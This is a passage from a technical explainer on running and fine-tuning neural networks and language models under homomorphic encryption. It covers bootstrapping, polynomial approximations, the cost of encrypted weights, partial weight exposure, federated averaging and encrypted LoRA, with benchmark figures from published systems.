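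Allowing more error also saves levels. Fan and colleagues first limited the error to 1/4096, which gave SiLU polynomials an average degree of 64 and an average depth of 6.2 levels. Raising SiLU's limit to about 0.02, along with smaller increases for other functions, cut the average degree to 23 and the average depth to 4.8 levels. Perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts text, was 12.79 with either set of polynomials, compared with 12.67 for the original model. The test ran without encryption, so it measured only the effect of the polynomials, and it used only eight short passages.

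### Refreshing a ciphertext

One softmax uses twelve levels, so a ciphertext cannot get through many layers. *Bootstrapping* restores levels by carrying out decryption under encryption, so the cloud never sees the message. In the earlier example, decrypting the ciphertext (123, 63) with the key 7 and the modulus 1000 gives 202, which stands for the weight 4.

1. **Raise the modulus.** The cloud treats the same two numbers as a ciphertext modulo 1,000,000. Ko points out that this takes no computation. The key holder would now get 63 − 861 = −798, which is 202 − 1000. There is room for more multiplications, but the ciphertext holds the old value plus an unknown multiple of 1000.
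2. **Move the coefficients into slots.** In a real ciphertext, an unwanted multiple has appeared in every coefficient of the polynomial, while CKKS multiplies slot by slot. The cloud therefore applies a matrix product that puts the coefficients into slots.
3. **Remove the multiples.** The cloud has to find the remainder after division by 1000. This is another missing function, so it uses a polynomial approximation.
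4. **Move the values back.** A second matrix product returns them to the coefficients.

A common way to approximate the remainder is with a sine wave, since both repeat every 1000. The approximation is accurate only when the remainder is small compared with the modulus, which is 1000 here. A remainder of 10 comes out as 9.99, but 202 comes out as 152, so real systems keep the remainder much smaller than the modulus.

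Steps 2 to 4 consist of multiplications, so they also use up levels. In Yu and colleagues' configuration, the first matrix product takes four levels, computing the remainder takes eight, and the second matrix product takes three. Together they use 15 of the raised ciphertext's levels, leaving 13 for the model. *Private Embedding Lookup with Encrypted Compact Queries under Fully Homomorphic Encryption* (2026) states that, for the procedure to succeed, raising the modulus must restore more levels than the other steps consume.

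Some systems do step 4 first, while the ciphertext is still small. *Low-Latency Bootstrapping for CKKS using Roots of Unity* (2026) reports that the work of refreshing a ciphertext grows only with the logarithm of the number of slots, so filling the slots with useful values first reduces the work per value.

### Looking up a table while refreshing

TFHE's look-up tables avoid polynomial approximation. Suppose a table maps the inputs 0, 1, 2 and 3 to 6, 7, 3 and 5. The cloud writes it as the polynomial 6 + 7X + 3X² + 5X³. If the encrypted input is 2, bootstrapping divides this polynomial by X² without revealing the 2. With the rule X⁴ = −1, the result is 3 + 5X − 6X² − 7X³. The cloud then extracts the constant term as a fresh encryption of 3.

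The table's length limits its precision. Yu and colleagues use 2,048 entries, which gives about 11 bits. In one example, they cover 1/x from 0.1 to 2.0 with four equal intervals, so an input of 0.22 returns 2.963 instead of 4.545. They then use more entries where the curve is steep and store a sloping line for each interval instead of a single value, which brings the result to 4.571.

TFHE's lack of packing matters more for functions that must be applied to many values. A softmax over 1,024 scores needs 1,024 exponentials but only one reciprocal, so Yu and colleagues compute the exponentials in CKKS and convert only their sum to TFHE. Together the two functions took 22 seconds on a processor, compared with 44 seconds using CKKS alone and 58 seconds using TFHE alone.

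Using a single table per function badly damaged four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, raising their perplexity by an average of 116%. Yu and colleagues' mixture of polynomials and refined tables raised it by 1.4%. They measured this by simulating the encrypted functions without encryption, because running whole test sets under encryption would take far too long.

*Private Embedding Lookup* describes a CKKS counterpart to this called *functional bootstrapping*. It replaces the remainder in step 3 with another function, such as the exponential, so one procedure both refreshes the ciphertext and computes the function.

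### Where to place the refreshes

The cloud can refresh a ciphertext by bootstrapping at many points in a model, and the choice of points matters because each bootstrap takes about a thousand times as long as a multiplication. Refreshing early wastes the levels the ciphertext still had. Restoring more levels than the next steps need slows those steps, because every operation takes longer on a ciphertext with a larger modulus.

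CacheMir treats the choice as a shortest-path problem. Each node in its graph is a layer paired with a number of remaining levels, and each edge's length is the time needed to compute the layer and, if necessary, refresh. The shortest path is the fastest schedule. Yu and colleagues add nodes for TFHE, so the same search also determines which functions to convert.

Such searches assume a computation of fixed size, but in text generation the computation grows because each new token has to be compared with all earlier ones. Kanpak and Unat (2026), in *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding*, replace the search with a rule. Each stage of the model needs a known number of levels, and the cloud refreshes a ciphertext only if it arrives with fewer. Since the number of levels never depends on the encrypted values, the schedule is known before the run starts.

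It also gives a formula for the number of refreshes. For GPT-2 small, a modest language model from 2019, with 33 tokens stored in three ciphertexts, the count is 96 × 3 × 33 + 731 × 3 + 54 = 11,751, exactly what Kanpak and Unat measured. They then reduced it in three ways:

| Version | Refreshes per generated token | Time on one H100 GPU |
|---|---|---|
| No optimisation | 11,751 | 4,715 s |
| Skip work that cannot reach the output | 10,023 | 4,059 s |
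| Also pack several values together before refreshing | 2,535 | 1,331 s |
| Also keep earlier keys and values in encrypted form | 1,072 | 544 s |

Processing the prompt still takes 4,630 seconds because there are no earlier results to reuse. With N = 65,536, each refresh uses 14 levels and leaves 13. With N = 32,768, it would leave none under the usual security standard.

The user encrypts the prompt, and the server holds the weights in plaintext. The weights were random, which doesn't affect the timing, but it means the experiment doesn't measure text quality. On nanoGPT, a smaller model, the encrypted version chose the same tokens as the unencrypted one for every prompt length from 40 to 52 tokens except 48.

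Kanpak and Unat traced the same failure, in an earlier configuration, to the reciprocal in softmax. As the text grew, the number to be inverted shrank until the error from one refresh was too large relative to it. Multiplying all such numbers by a larger constant would have pushed others past 2, where the iteration diverges.

### No branching on encrypted values

An ordinary program can test a value and run one of two branches depending on the result. A cloud that cannot read the value doesn't know which branch to run, and if it could find out, the choice would reveal something about the input. It therefore always has to compute the results of both branches, A and B, and combine them as cA + (1 − c)B, where c is the encrypted result of the test, 1 or 0.

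The operations and their order must therefore be the same for every input of a given length. Kanpak and Unat confirmed this with three prompts, which all needed the same number of refreshes at each of the eight steps they compared.

**Choosing the next token.** The cloud must process every token in the vocabulary to choose one without learning which it chose. Kanpak and Unat use CutMax, a method from *Efficient Decoding Methods for Language Models on Encrypted Data* (2025) that avoids comparisons by repeatedly increasing the highest score's share of the total. Squaring the shares and rescaling them to sum to 1 has this effect. For example, shares of 0.706, 0.259 and 0.034 become 0.880, 0.118 and 0.002 after one round, then 0.982, 0.018 and nearly 0 after two. With more rounds, the highest share approaches 1 and the others approach 0.

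In the 2025 tests, CutMax found the right token for all 100 prompts at vocabulary sizes of 32,768 and 151,936 tokens. Kanpak and Unat found that their encrypted model can return the token with the second-highest score when the top two scores are very close.

To continue the text, the cloud multiplies the encrypted list by a table holding the numbers for every token. This multiplies every row except the winner's by zero, so the sum is the winner's row, still encrypted. The cloud adds it to the stored text and starts on the next token. Earlier systems had to send the scores to the user, who decrypted them, chose a token and sent it back encrypted. Kanpak and Unat estimate that doing the same here would save only 2.2% of the server's time, and the user would have to stay online for 4.72 hours to get 16 tokens.

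Always choosing the highest-scoring word makes the text predictable, whereas most chatbots pick each word at random, weighted by its probability. Lim and colleagues describe newer methods for making this random choice under encryption. One of them, Hyperion, takes considerably less computation than finding the highest score.

A model normally marks the end of its answer with a special token, and the server stops generating when it detects that token. The server can't distinguish an encrypted end token from any other, so the user has to set the number of tokens in advance and discard whatever comes after the end. If the user asks for 16 tokens and the answer ends after five, the remaining eleven take another 1.7 hours at 544 seconds each.

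**Expert routing.** Many large models are *mixtures of experts*. For each token, a small network called a router chooses a few of many sub-networks, called experts, and the server runs only those. If the choice is encrypted, the server has to run all the experts and multiply the unwanted results by zero, which removes the saving in computation.

Letting the cloud see the choice instead can reveal information about the input. *CipherGenome* (2026), a system for encrypted mixtures of experts that process DNA sequences, measures how much information leaks. It simulates a coordinating server that records how many tokens go to each expert, then trains classifiers to guess which of 16 genomes the input came from. It also tests padding the counts to hide the differences.

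**Sparse attention.** Some models save time by comparing each token with only some of the earlier ones. This works under encryption if the model selects tokens by position, such as the last 100, because positions are public. Kanpak and Unat use the same principle to skip computations whose results cannot affect the output. If the selection depends on the tokens' content, the cloud cannot tell which comparisons to skip. *MOAI* (2026), another system for encrypted transformers, mentions a related shortcut, dropping unimportant tokens partway through the model, but reports no known fully homomorphic version.

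Kanpak and Unat expect their placement rule to work for mixtures of experts and sparse attention too, with a different formula for the number of refreshes. That would make the amount of computation predictable, but it would not restore the reduction these methods normally get from choosing what to compute.

### How faithful the encrypted models are

A system can avoid some of these difficulties by running an easier model or encrypting less of the prompt. *SoK* (Al Badawi, Alexandru et al., 2026), a systematic review of encrypted language models, counts 20 CKKS frameworks that have run models of up to 8 billion parameters from start to finish. But only 20% of the implementations it surveys both keep the entire prompt encrypted and are *model-preserving*, meaning that they run a standard model without retraining it or replacing parts of its architecture.

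*Scaling up Privacy-Preserving ML*, for example, processes a prompt of 4,096 tokens but encrypts only the last 128. That may work for a user asking a private question about a public document. The review's criterion doesn't require encrypted weights, so even a model-preserving system may let the cloud read the weights.

Accuracy holds up well in systems that preserve the model. Al Badawi and colleagues report that CKKS approximations keep it high on practical tasks, for models from BERT-Tiny to Llama 3 8B. They conclude that the missing functions are no longer a fundamental obstacle and that the main barrier is speed, with encrypted inference roughly ten thousand times slower than unencrypted inference. *MOAI* reports that encryption had a negligible effect on Llama 3 8B's scores on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests.

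The choice of interval still matters. When Yu and colleagues used *MOAI*'s softmax in their own implementation, it failed on the range of scores that large language models produce. The scores spanned less than 64 in 31 of Llama 3 8B's 32 layers, but up to 109 in the last. CacheMir's polynomials worked on this range, raising the model's perplexity by only 1.4%. High accuracy on classification tests therefore doesn't establish that the same approximation will work for generating text.

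Designers willing to change the model can replace the missing functions with simpler ones. *ELLMo* (Guzelhan, Daksha and colleagues, 2026) uses a softmax that estimates the maximum statistically and a normalisation that avoids encrypted division. These changes reduced bootstrapping by up to 46% and lowered accuracy on three tasks by 0 to 1.5%. The tests used BERT-Tiny, so the accuracy loss on a large model could be quite different.

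*PowerSoftmax* (Zimerman, Adir and colleagues, 2026) contrasts such replacements with approximating an already trained model, which takes high-degree polynomials. Replacing a function usually means retraining the model, because its weights were trained to work with the original function. The model owner then needs suitable training data and enough computing power, and has to test the retrained model because its answers may differ from those of the original model. Published results for the original model may also no longer apply.

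The speed advantage of replacing functions is also less clear than it was. Lim and colleagues list 344 seconds for Powerformer, which runs a modified and retrained version of the text-classification model BERT-Base. Tricycle, a more recent system that approximates the original functions, takes 101 seconds.

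## What changes when the weights themselves are encrypted

Encrypting the weights makes the stored model much larger and every multiplication by a weight slower. The polynomials that replace functions the encryption scheme doesn't support can stay the same.

### Storing 8 billion encrypted weights

A model with 8 billion weights, the size of Llama 3 8B, takes up 16 GB in the usual 16-bit format. A CKKS ciphertext with N = 65,536 has 32,768 slots, so the owner needs about 244,000 ciphertexts to encrypt the model if every slot holds a different weight.

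Each ciphertext has two polynomials with 65,536 coefficients each. With an 800-bit modulus, a coefficient takes 100 bytes, so a ciphertext takes 2 × 65,536 × 100 bytes, or 13.1 MB, and the whole model takes about 3.2 TB, 200 times its original size. With a 100-bit modulus, a ciphertext takes 1.6 MB and the model about 0.4 TB. An H100, the GPU that Kanpak and Unat used, normally has 80 GB of memory, so the model would fill forty H100s with the 800-bit modulus and five with the 100-bit modulus.

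The choice of modulus determines where in the computation the cloud can use a weight. Suppose each level takes 40 bits and the last 60 bits have to remain for decryption. A weight encrypted with an 800-bit modulus then has 18 levels, and one encrypted with a 100-bit modulus has one. The cloud has to bring two ciphertexts to the same level before multiplying them, and the product has one level fewer. Multiplying by the one-level weight therefore gives a product with no levels left, even if the other ciphertext started with many.

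With 100-bit weights, the cloud would have to bootstrap the result of every matrix product before multiplying it again. A transformer layer uses weights at four points: for the queries, keys and values, for the attention output, and on the way into and out of the feed-forward network. Each layer would therefore need at least four rounds of bootstrapping. The owner can avoid some of this by encrypting each matrix with the modulus that the schedule calls for, which would put the total size between 0.4 and 3.2 TB.

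These figures assume no compression. The first polynomial of a fresh ciphertext is purely random, so an owner who encrypts with the secret key can halve the upload by replacing it with a short seed from which the cloud regenerates it. CKKS slots hold complex numbers, and Intoci, Sav and colleagues (2023) also halve the number of ciphertexts in *slytherin*, a framework for encrypted inference, by putting a second weight in each slot's imaginary part. Four-bit weights would shrink the unencrypted model to 4 GB, but lower precision doesn't shrink the encrypted model in the same way, because a slot takes up the same space whatever number it holds.

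Readable weights also grow, because the cloud has to encode them as a polynomial before multiplying a ciphertext by them. The polynomial takes half as much space as a ciphertext with the same modulus. *AEGIS* (2026), a system for running encrypted transformers on several GPUs, keeps all its weights in this form. Encoding them in advance cut the time for one of BERT's matrix products, over 128 tokens, from 354 to 270 seconds. A cloud short of memory could instead keep the compact 16 GB version and encode the weights as it goes, but it can't do this with encrypted weights.

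### What an encrypted weight adds to the running time

The rough estimate by Rizomiliotis and colleagues that multiplying two ciphertexts takes ten times as long as multiplying a ciphertext by a plaintext turns out to be too low by their own measurements. They timed the separate steps in SEAL, Microsoft's encryption library. In this table, 1 is the time for a plaintext multiplication at the smaller setting:

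| Step | N = 4,096, two levels | N = 16,384, eight levels |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply a ciphertext by a plaintext | 1 | 16 |
| Multiply two ciphertexts | 2.7 | 60 |
| Relinearise the product | 16.1 | 477 |
| Rescale | 7.6 | 175.7 |

Multiplying by an encrypted weight, including relinearisation, takes 19 times as long as multiplying by an unencrypted one at the smaller setting and 34 times as long at the larger. CKKS also has to rescale after multiplying by either kind of weight, and if it does this after every multiplication, the ratios fall to 3.1 and 3.7.

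*HeLayers* (2020), a framework that searches for the best way to pack a network's data, measured a whole network by running the CryptoNets digit classifier on encrypted images. A batch of 8,192 images took 13.5 seconds with readable weights and 41.3 with encrypted ones, again a ratio of 3.1. This layout uses the slots only to hold different images, so the cloud doesn't need rotations and spends most of its time multiplying by weights.

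Encrypting the weights raised the time for a single image from 0.48 to 0.56 seconds, an increase of only 17%. A prediction in that layout takes 32 multiplications and 89 rotations, and encrypting the weights doesn't change how long the rotations take.

The extra computation may also be moderate for very large matrices. *Fast Homomorphic Linear Algebra with BLAS* (Bae, Cheon and colleagues, 2025) turns encrypted matrix products into ordinary ones, which standard numerical software computes very efficiently. The method collects the two parts of many ciphertexts into two large matrices, A and B. Multiplying by an unencrypted weight matrix then takes two ordinary products, one with A and one with B, or only one if the cloud can prepare the weights in advance. If the weights are encrypted as well, both the weights and the inputs have two parts, so the computation takes four ordinary products.

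Bae and colleagues found that encrypted multiplication of square matrices took 4 to 12 times as long as the same multiplication without encryption. An earlier method they cite was more than 100,000 times slower than unencrypted arithmetic.

The four-product method requires matrices with dimensions of at least N, which must be at least several thousand for adequate security. One of the dimensions is the number of tokens, so the method suits long prompts better than text generation, in which the cloud multiplies each matrix by the values for one new token. Bae and colleagues' general method for multiplying an encrypted matrix by an encrypted vector takes eight ordinary products. They themselves describe the weights in encrypted language models as readable.

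### Networks that have run with encrypted weights

Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Secure Outsourced Matrix Computation and Application to Neural Networks*, presented what they believed was the first homomorphic system to encrypt both the model and the data. In their design, a model provider uploads encrypted weights to a public cloud, which applies them to other people's encrypted images. Chiang (2022), in *Volley Revolver*, ran a similar digit classifier with a different way of packing matrices. *HeLayers* and Intoci and colleagues tested larger networks:

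| System | Weights in the network | Inputs | Images per run | Time per run | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | About 17,000 | Encrypted | 64 | 29 s | 98.1% |
| Chiang | About 174,000 | Encrypted | 32 | 287 s | 98.6% |
| Intoci and colleagues | About 1 million | Readable | 585 | 2,700 s | About 2% lost to encryption |
| *HeLayers* (AlexNet) | About 60 million in the standard version | Encrypted | 1 | 358 s | 80.6% |

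The first three networks classify handwritten digits. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, classifies chest scans here. A model with 8 billion weights is more than 100 times the size of AlexNet and more than 400,000 times the size of the network Jiang and colleagues used.

The two smallest systems used far more storage per weight than the 400 bytes implied by the 3.2 TB estimate. Jiang and colleagues could have fitted their 17,000 weights into five ciphertexts, but they used 468, which took 166 MB, or nearly 10,000 bytes per weight. Each of the 196 weights in the image filters has its own ciphertext, with a copy of the weight in every slot.

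The next layer takes another 256 ciphertexts because the model provider uploads 64 rearranged versions of each block of weights, so the cloud doesn't have to rearrange them under encryption. This cut the layer's time from an expected 37 seconds to 21. Chiang's model takes 52 ciphertexts and about 1 GB, although six could have held all the weights. A similar speed-up for a large model might therefore require much more than 3.2 TB.

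The timings of these two systems are hard to compare. Chiang used a cloud server with 40 virtual processors and gives 1.69 seconds for the method of Jiang and colleagues, who reported 28.59 seconds. Both chose settings at which the best known attacks would take about 2⁸⁰ operations. The usual standard today is 2¹²⁸, which would generally require larger ciphertexts and more time.

Intoci and colleagues ran a 50-layer network on machines with 12-core processors. A batch took 2,497 seconds with readable weights and encrypted images, and 2,700 seconds with encrypted weights and readable images. The second setup took only 8% longer, even though nearly all its multiplications by weights were between two ciphertexts. This is probably because most of the running time goes to bootstrapping and to evaluating the degree-63 polynomials that replace the network's non-linear functions, and both take just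 as long with readable weights.

A third test, with weights and images both encrypted, took only 614 seconds, but two differences in the setup shortened the run. Three model providers held shares of the secret key and refreshed the ciphertexts together, which is much faster than having one cloud do so alone, and the batch was about half the size.

The 8% figure may not apply to language models either. The 50-layer network has about 20,000 weights per layer, while Llama 3 8B has more than 200 million, so multiplying by weights could take a larger share of Llama's running time.

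*HeLayers* ran AlexNet on a 44-core server with 750 GB of memory. Encrypting the weights raised the time for one image from 182 to 358 seconds and memory use from 124 to 223 GB. Memory use nearly doubled, as one would expect when encrypted weights take two polynomials instead of one. In a separate test on a single processor thread, encrypting the model took about half an hour, but the owner only has to do this once.

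Replacing functions that CKKS doesn't support reduced AlexNet's accuracy from 86.1% to 80.6%. Running the modified network under encryption caused no further loss.

### Transformers

No published measurement from 2025 or 2026 appears to cover a transformer with all its weights encrypted. Fan and colleagues aim to protect users' prompts, and *General Linear-Layer Algorithms for Privacy-Preserving Transformer Inference* (2026) likewise assumes that the server holds the pretrained weights and hides them only from the client. Some of the necessary software exists, since *MOAI* multiplies encrypted matrices by each other in the attention step, and a cloud could use similar routines for encrypted weights.

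The closest example is *Felid* (2026), a design for fine-tuning transformers on encrypted data. It multiplies encrypted vectors by an encrypted weight matrix in the classification head, the small part at the end that turns the transformer's output into a label. Its packing repeats the weights, so for a batch of b inputs, the matrix takes up b times as many slots as it has entries.

To generate one token of text, the cloud has to use each of the 8 billion weights at least once, which takes at least 244,000 slot-by-slot multiplications. By a rough calculation from the speeds reported in *FEnc²*, these would take 37 seconds with readable weights and about 20 minutes with encrypted ones.

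Relinearisation would take most of those 20 minutes, but the cloud could avoid much of it by adding up products first and relinearising the sums. Rizomiliotis and colleagues found that the multiplications alone take only about three to four times as long with encrypted weights as with readable ones. The real times would depend on the hardware and ciphertext size, and the cloud would still have to do all the rotations and bootstrapping.

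*Efficient Decoding Methods for Language Models on Encrypted Data* describes encrypted weights and encrypted queries as the two common settings for language models, and states that the choice between them affects only latency. This is true of its method for picking the next token, which works on encrypted scores in both settings. For the whole model, the choice also affects how much memory the cloud needs and who can hold the secret key.

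In *360 Privacy for Machine Learning*, Zama, a homomorphic encryption software company, argues against encrypting weights. It says multiplications between ciphertexts are orders of magnitude slower and recommends keeping the weights readable on a server that the model owner trusts. The results above suggest a much smaller slowdown for a whole CKKS network. The recommendation also doesn't help owners who have to rent machines from a provider they don't trust.

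Zama also objects that a user who can send unlimited queries to an encrypted model can still learn about it from the answers, so the owner has to limit the number of queries as well. This objection would apply even if computing on encrypted weights were fast.

### Encrypted weights with readable inputs

If the input isn't secret, only the first layer needs less computation, because its output is encrypted. The time saved depends on how much of the encrypted work is in that layer.

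The researchers at the software company SAP who wrote *Security for Distributed Deep Neural Networks* tested a case where it saves a lot. They encrypted only the classifier, the last part of a small image network, on the grounds that the earlier part, which extracts features from the image, is usually a standard design. The network ran on a Jetson TX2, a small computer for use outside data centres, and took 0.09 seconds per image without encryption. At the usual security level, the encrypted versions took much longer:

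| Encrypted part | Readable features | Encrypted features |
|---|---|---|
| Last layer | 2.1 s | 19.2 s |
| Last two layers | 43.7 s | 367.1 s |
| Last two layers, with x² + 2x between them | 287.2 s | 2,902.6 s |

The encrypted part ran eight to ten times faster when the features were left unencrypted. If only the last layer is encrypted, the cloud then never multiplies two ciphertexts. The gain probably persists with two encrypted layers because the first accounts for most of the computation. In the CryptoNets-style network that Boemer and colleagues tested, by contrast, leaving the inputs unencrypted cut the time only from 59.5 to 53.3 seconds.

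Encrypting only part of the network still increased the model to 8.22 times its original size of 9.6 MB in the best case.

This arrangement is most useful for very shallow models. A credit-scoring model that computes a weighted sum of an applicant's details has only one layer, so it gets the full benefit.

Leaving the prompt unencrypted would save almost no computation in a language model with encrypted weights. The cloud could look up each token's row in the encrypted embedding table without multiplying anything, but that row is a ciphertext, so even the first matrix product is between ciphertexts. If the owner left the table unencrypted, three matrix products in the first layer would take much less computation, out of more than 200 in Llama 3 8B. Each new token also comes out encrypted, so the owner would have to decrypt it and send it back, or the cloud would have to continue with an encrypted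 input.

Intoci and colleagues propose leaving inputs unencrypted so that customers can try out a model on their own machines before buying it. The customer runs the encrypted model on unencrypted data and gets an encrypted prediction. Before sending it to the owner for decryption, the customer adds an encryption of zero under a temporary key. The owner can then remove its own layer of encryption without seeing the prediction.

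### Leaving some of the weights readable

Rizomiliotis and colleagues propose a compromise called *partially oblivious inference*. The owner encrypts some of the weights and gives the cloud the rest in plaintext, which reduces the number of multiplications between ciphertexts. Weights that share a ciphertext must be encrypted or exposed together.

One experiment simulated a semi-honest cloud that tries to rebuild the model from its exposed weights. The cloud knows the architecture and fills in each missing weight with zero, the average of the known weights in that layer or a random number. It then measures how accurately the rebuilt network classifies images. The experiment was run on a simple digit classifier and a larger network for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten categories, with either randomly chosen weights or those with the largest values hidden.

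The table gives the accuracy of the most successful way of filling the gaps, averaged over ten runs. Guessing at random gives about 10%.

| Share of weights encrypted | Digits, random weights hidden | Digits, largest weights hidden | CIFAR-10, random weights hidden | CIFAR-10, largest weights hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.0% | 98.8% | 80.5% | 79.7% |
| 20% | 95.4% | 87.7% | 28.2% | 18.9% |
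| 50% | 81.8% | 43.2% | 10.2% | 10.3% |
| 80% | 19.4% | 20.1% | 10.0% | 10.3% |

Rizomiliotis and colleagues conclude that the owner of the CIFAR-10 network can expose 80% of the weights with practically no effect on security. The cloud's copy is then poor, though still better than guessing. For the digit classifier, exposing 80% gives the cloud a copy that is nearly as good as the original when the hidden weights are chosen at random, and fairly good when the largest weights are hidden. An owner would therefore have to test each model before deciding how much to expose.

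Exposing 80% of the weights reportedly makes the multiplications four times faster, but this figure excludes rescaling. With rescaling included, the multiplications in a small layer with 128 inputs and 10 outputs are only twice as fast. Both figures also exclude rotations and non-linear functions, so the saving for a whole network would be smaller still.

A more serious weakness is that the simulated attack is weak. Rizomiliotis and colleagues assume that the cloud has enough images to check its copy but not enough to train it. Engineers often delete a large share of a network's weights to make it smaller and then recover most of the lost accuracy with a little more training. A cloud with suitable data could try to make up for the missing weights in the same way, although hiding the largest ones should make this harder.

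They also allow for the possibility that the owner built the model from a public one, but none of the simulated attacks uses this. If a company fine-tuned a public language model and encrypted a fifth of its weights, the cloud provider could replace the encrypted weights with those from the public model, which may differ only slightly.

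## Training, fine-tuning and averaging encrypted parameters

A cloud can also help produce or change a model's weights while they are encrypted. This becomes less practical the more the cloud has to multiply ciphertexts by each other. To average copies of a model that several participants trained separately, it only needs to scale and add ciphertexts. To fine-tune a model by training a small add-on, it also has to multiply some ciphertexts by each other. Training a whole network requires these multiplications in every layer, over many updates that each start from the result of the last.

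### Averaging updates from many participants

In *federated learning*, participants such as hospitals each train a copy of the same model on their own data. They send the new weights to a server, which averages them and returns the result for the next round. The data stay with the participants, but a server that can read one participant's weights can sometimes reconstruct the images or text used in training. Encrypting the weights prevents this and hides the model from the server.

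Jin, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *FedML-HE*, built a system for this with CKKS. By default, a trusted key authority generates one key pair and gives it to all participants, but the server doesn't get the secret key. One round then works like this:

1. Each participant trains its copy on its own data, without encryption.
2. It encrypts the new weights under the common public key and uploads them.
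3. The server multiplies each participant's ciphertexts by a readable number, such as that participant's share of the data, and adds the results.
4. Each participant downloads the encrypted average and decrypts it.

Suppose three hospitals have 50%, 30% and 20% of the data, and one weight has reached 0.20, 0.26 and 0.32 in their copies of the model. The server computes 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.3 × 0.26 + 0.2 × 0.32 = 0.242 without learning any of the three values.

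Computing a weighted average of encrypted parameters takes one multiplicative level and no rotations, relinearisation or bootstrapping. NVIDIA's federated learning software avoids the encrypted multiplication by having participants scale their parameters before encrypting them. Jin and colleagues object that participants then learn how the server weights them, which can reveal something about the other participants.

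They measured these overheads with three participants:

| Model | Weights | Time, unencrypted | Time, encrypted | Model file, unencrypted | Model file, encrypted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 26 million | 5.4 s | 46.7 s | 98 MB | 1.58 GB |
| BERT | 109 million | 19.7 s | 136.9 s | 418 MB | 6.78 GB |
| Llama 2 | 6.7 billion | 40 min | 3.6 h | 13.5 GB | 417 GB |

An encrypted weight takes about 62 bytes in both BERT and Llama 2. This is close to the 50 bytes per weight implied by the earlier estimate for single-level ciphertexts, and averaging needs only one level.

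For large models, uploading is a bigger problem than computation. Jin and colleagues used a speed of 15.6 MB per second for a connection between the western United States and northern Europe. At that speed, a participant would need 7.4 hours to upload the encrypted Llama 2, compared with 14 minutes for the unencrypted file.

Since all participants hold the same secret key, any one of them could help the server decrypt everyone's uploads, unless they split the key among themselves. Every participant also sees the averaged model, so this method protects the model from the server but not from the participants.

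### Encrypting only the most sensitive weights

To reduce the overhead, Jin and colleagues encrypt only the weights that reveal most about the training data. Each participant calculates how strongly each weight's gradient (the direction and size of its change in training) depends on the correct answer to a training example. The server combines these scores under encryption, and all participants then encrypt the same set of high-scoring weights.

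Encrypting all 86 million weights of an image model raised the time from 17.7 to 112.5 seconds and the file size from 330 MB to 5.35 GB. Encrypting only a tenth of the weights raised the time to 30.9 seconds and the file size to 844 MB.

In tests on a small image network, encrypting the most sensitive 10% of weights stopped a standard attack from reconstructing training images. When the weights were chosen at random, 42.5% had to be encrypted to stop it. For text, encrypting the most sensitive 30% of BERT's weights gave better protection than encrypting a random 75%. Jin and colleagues recommend encrypting the most sensitive 30% of weights, plus the first and last layers.

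These results depend on which attacks the researchers tried. *Advancing Practical Homomorphic Encryption for Federated Learning* (2025) criticises research on selective encryption for supporting its privacy claims almost entirely with experiments and little theory. Jin and colleagues give a theoretical bound on how much the server can learn about any one person, but it requires participants to add random noise to the unencrypted weights. By their formula, encrypting the most sensitive 10% of weights multiplies the bound by (1 − 0.1)² = 0.81. A 19% reduction doesn't explain why the attack failed completely, and a better attack might succeed.

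Selective encryption also gives a model owner little protection. It hides the weights that reveal the training data, which aren't necessarily the ones that make the model valuable, and the server can read the rest.

Later systems mostly change which weights each participant encrypts. Li, Yan and colleagues (2025) found that slow devices hold up the rest when every participant encrypts the same set of weights, so *SenseCrypt* chooses a set for each device. However, according to *SHE-LoRA* (2025), which applies selective encryption to language models, ciphertexts and averaging times can grow substantially if participants don't coordinate their choices. *HADES* (2026) combines selective encryption with a secret key divided among the participants, to protect against attacks by participants as well as by the server.

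### Fine-tuning a small add-on

Companies often adapt an existing model with *low-rank adaptation*, or LoRA, which leaves a weight matrix W unchanged and trains two thin matrices, A and B, whose product is added to W. A 768 × 768 matrix W has 589,824 entries. If A has two columns and B has two rows, they have 3,072 entries in total.

If a user sends encrypted training data, any weights the server learns from them are encrypted too. Fine-tuning the whole model would therefore leave every weight encrypted. With LoRA, the original weights W stay in plaintext, and only the small trained matrices A and B are encrypted. For an encrypted input X, the server computes XW with plaintext-ciphertext multiplications and (XA)B with two much smaller products between ciphertexts.

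Rho, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Encryption-Friendly LLM Architecture*, tested encrypted fine-tuning on a two-layer BERT-style model with 128-token inputs. Multiplying an encrypted input by a 768 × 768 matrix took 0.28 seconds with unencrypted weights and 1.26 seconds with encrypted ones. One fine-tuning step took 424 seconds when they trained all the weights and 77 seconds with LoRA. Replacing softmax with a simpler function reduced the LoRA step to 61 seconds.

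LoRA saved time mostly in the optimizer, which turns gradients into new weights. The optimizer has to compute an inverse square root for every weight it updates, and CKKS can only approximate that operation. LoRA reduced the number of ciphertexts holding trainable weights from 368 to 15, and the optimizer's time from 253 to 10 seconds.

The same tests include a rare measurement of a transformer running with encrypted weights. The model took 61.8 seconds to process an input after full fine-tuning, with the weights of both layers encrypted, and 42.4 seconds with an unencrypted base model and encrypted LoRA matrices. Encrypting all the layer weights added 46% to the processing time, which fits the moderate slowdowns measured for image networks, though two layers are a small sample.

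*Felid* fine-tunes a similar two-layer model on 16 examples at once in 651 seconds on an H200 GPU, or 41 seconds per example. Bootstrapping takes 407 seconds of the total. *Felid* reports an eightfold speed-up over the method of Rho and colleagues, but the baseline is a reimplementation that took 327 seconds per example. Rho and colleagues themselves reported 61 seconds on a cheaper GPU with a proprietary encryption library, so the real improvement may be much smaller.

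Even at these speeds, fine-tuning a tiny model takes days. Rho and colleagues needed 202 hours on eight GPUs for one pass over their slowest data set. Encryption lowers accuracy only slightly. *Felid*'s average score on three language tasks fell from 0.750 to 0.746 with one of its two softmax replacements and from 0.755 to 0.736 with the other.

In both systems, the server can read the base model, and Rho and colleagues state that their approach doesn't address weight theft. The approach could still suit a company that fine-tunes a public model on secret data, because the company's only secret weights would be A and B, which stay encrypted under its key.

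In *Private LoRA Fine-tuning of Open-Source LLMs with Homomorphic Encryption* (2025), the client keeps the LoRA matrices A and B and never sends them to the server, even in encrypted form. The client encrypts the values entering a layer, and the server multiplies them by the public base weights and returns the result. The client decrypts it, adds the contribution of A and B, and continues with the next layer. The server doesn't need to multiply ciphertexts together or bootstrap them.

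In return, the client has to stay online throughout the training, because it exchanges ciphertexts with the server at every such layer.

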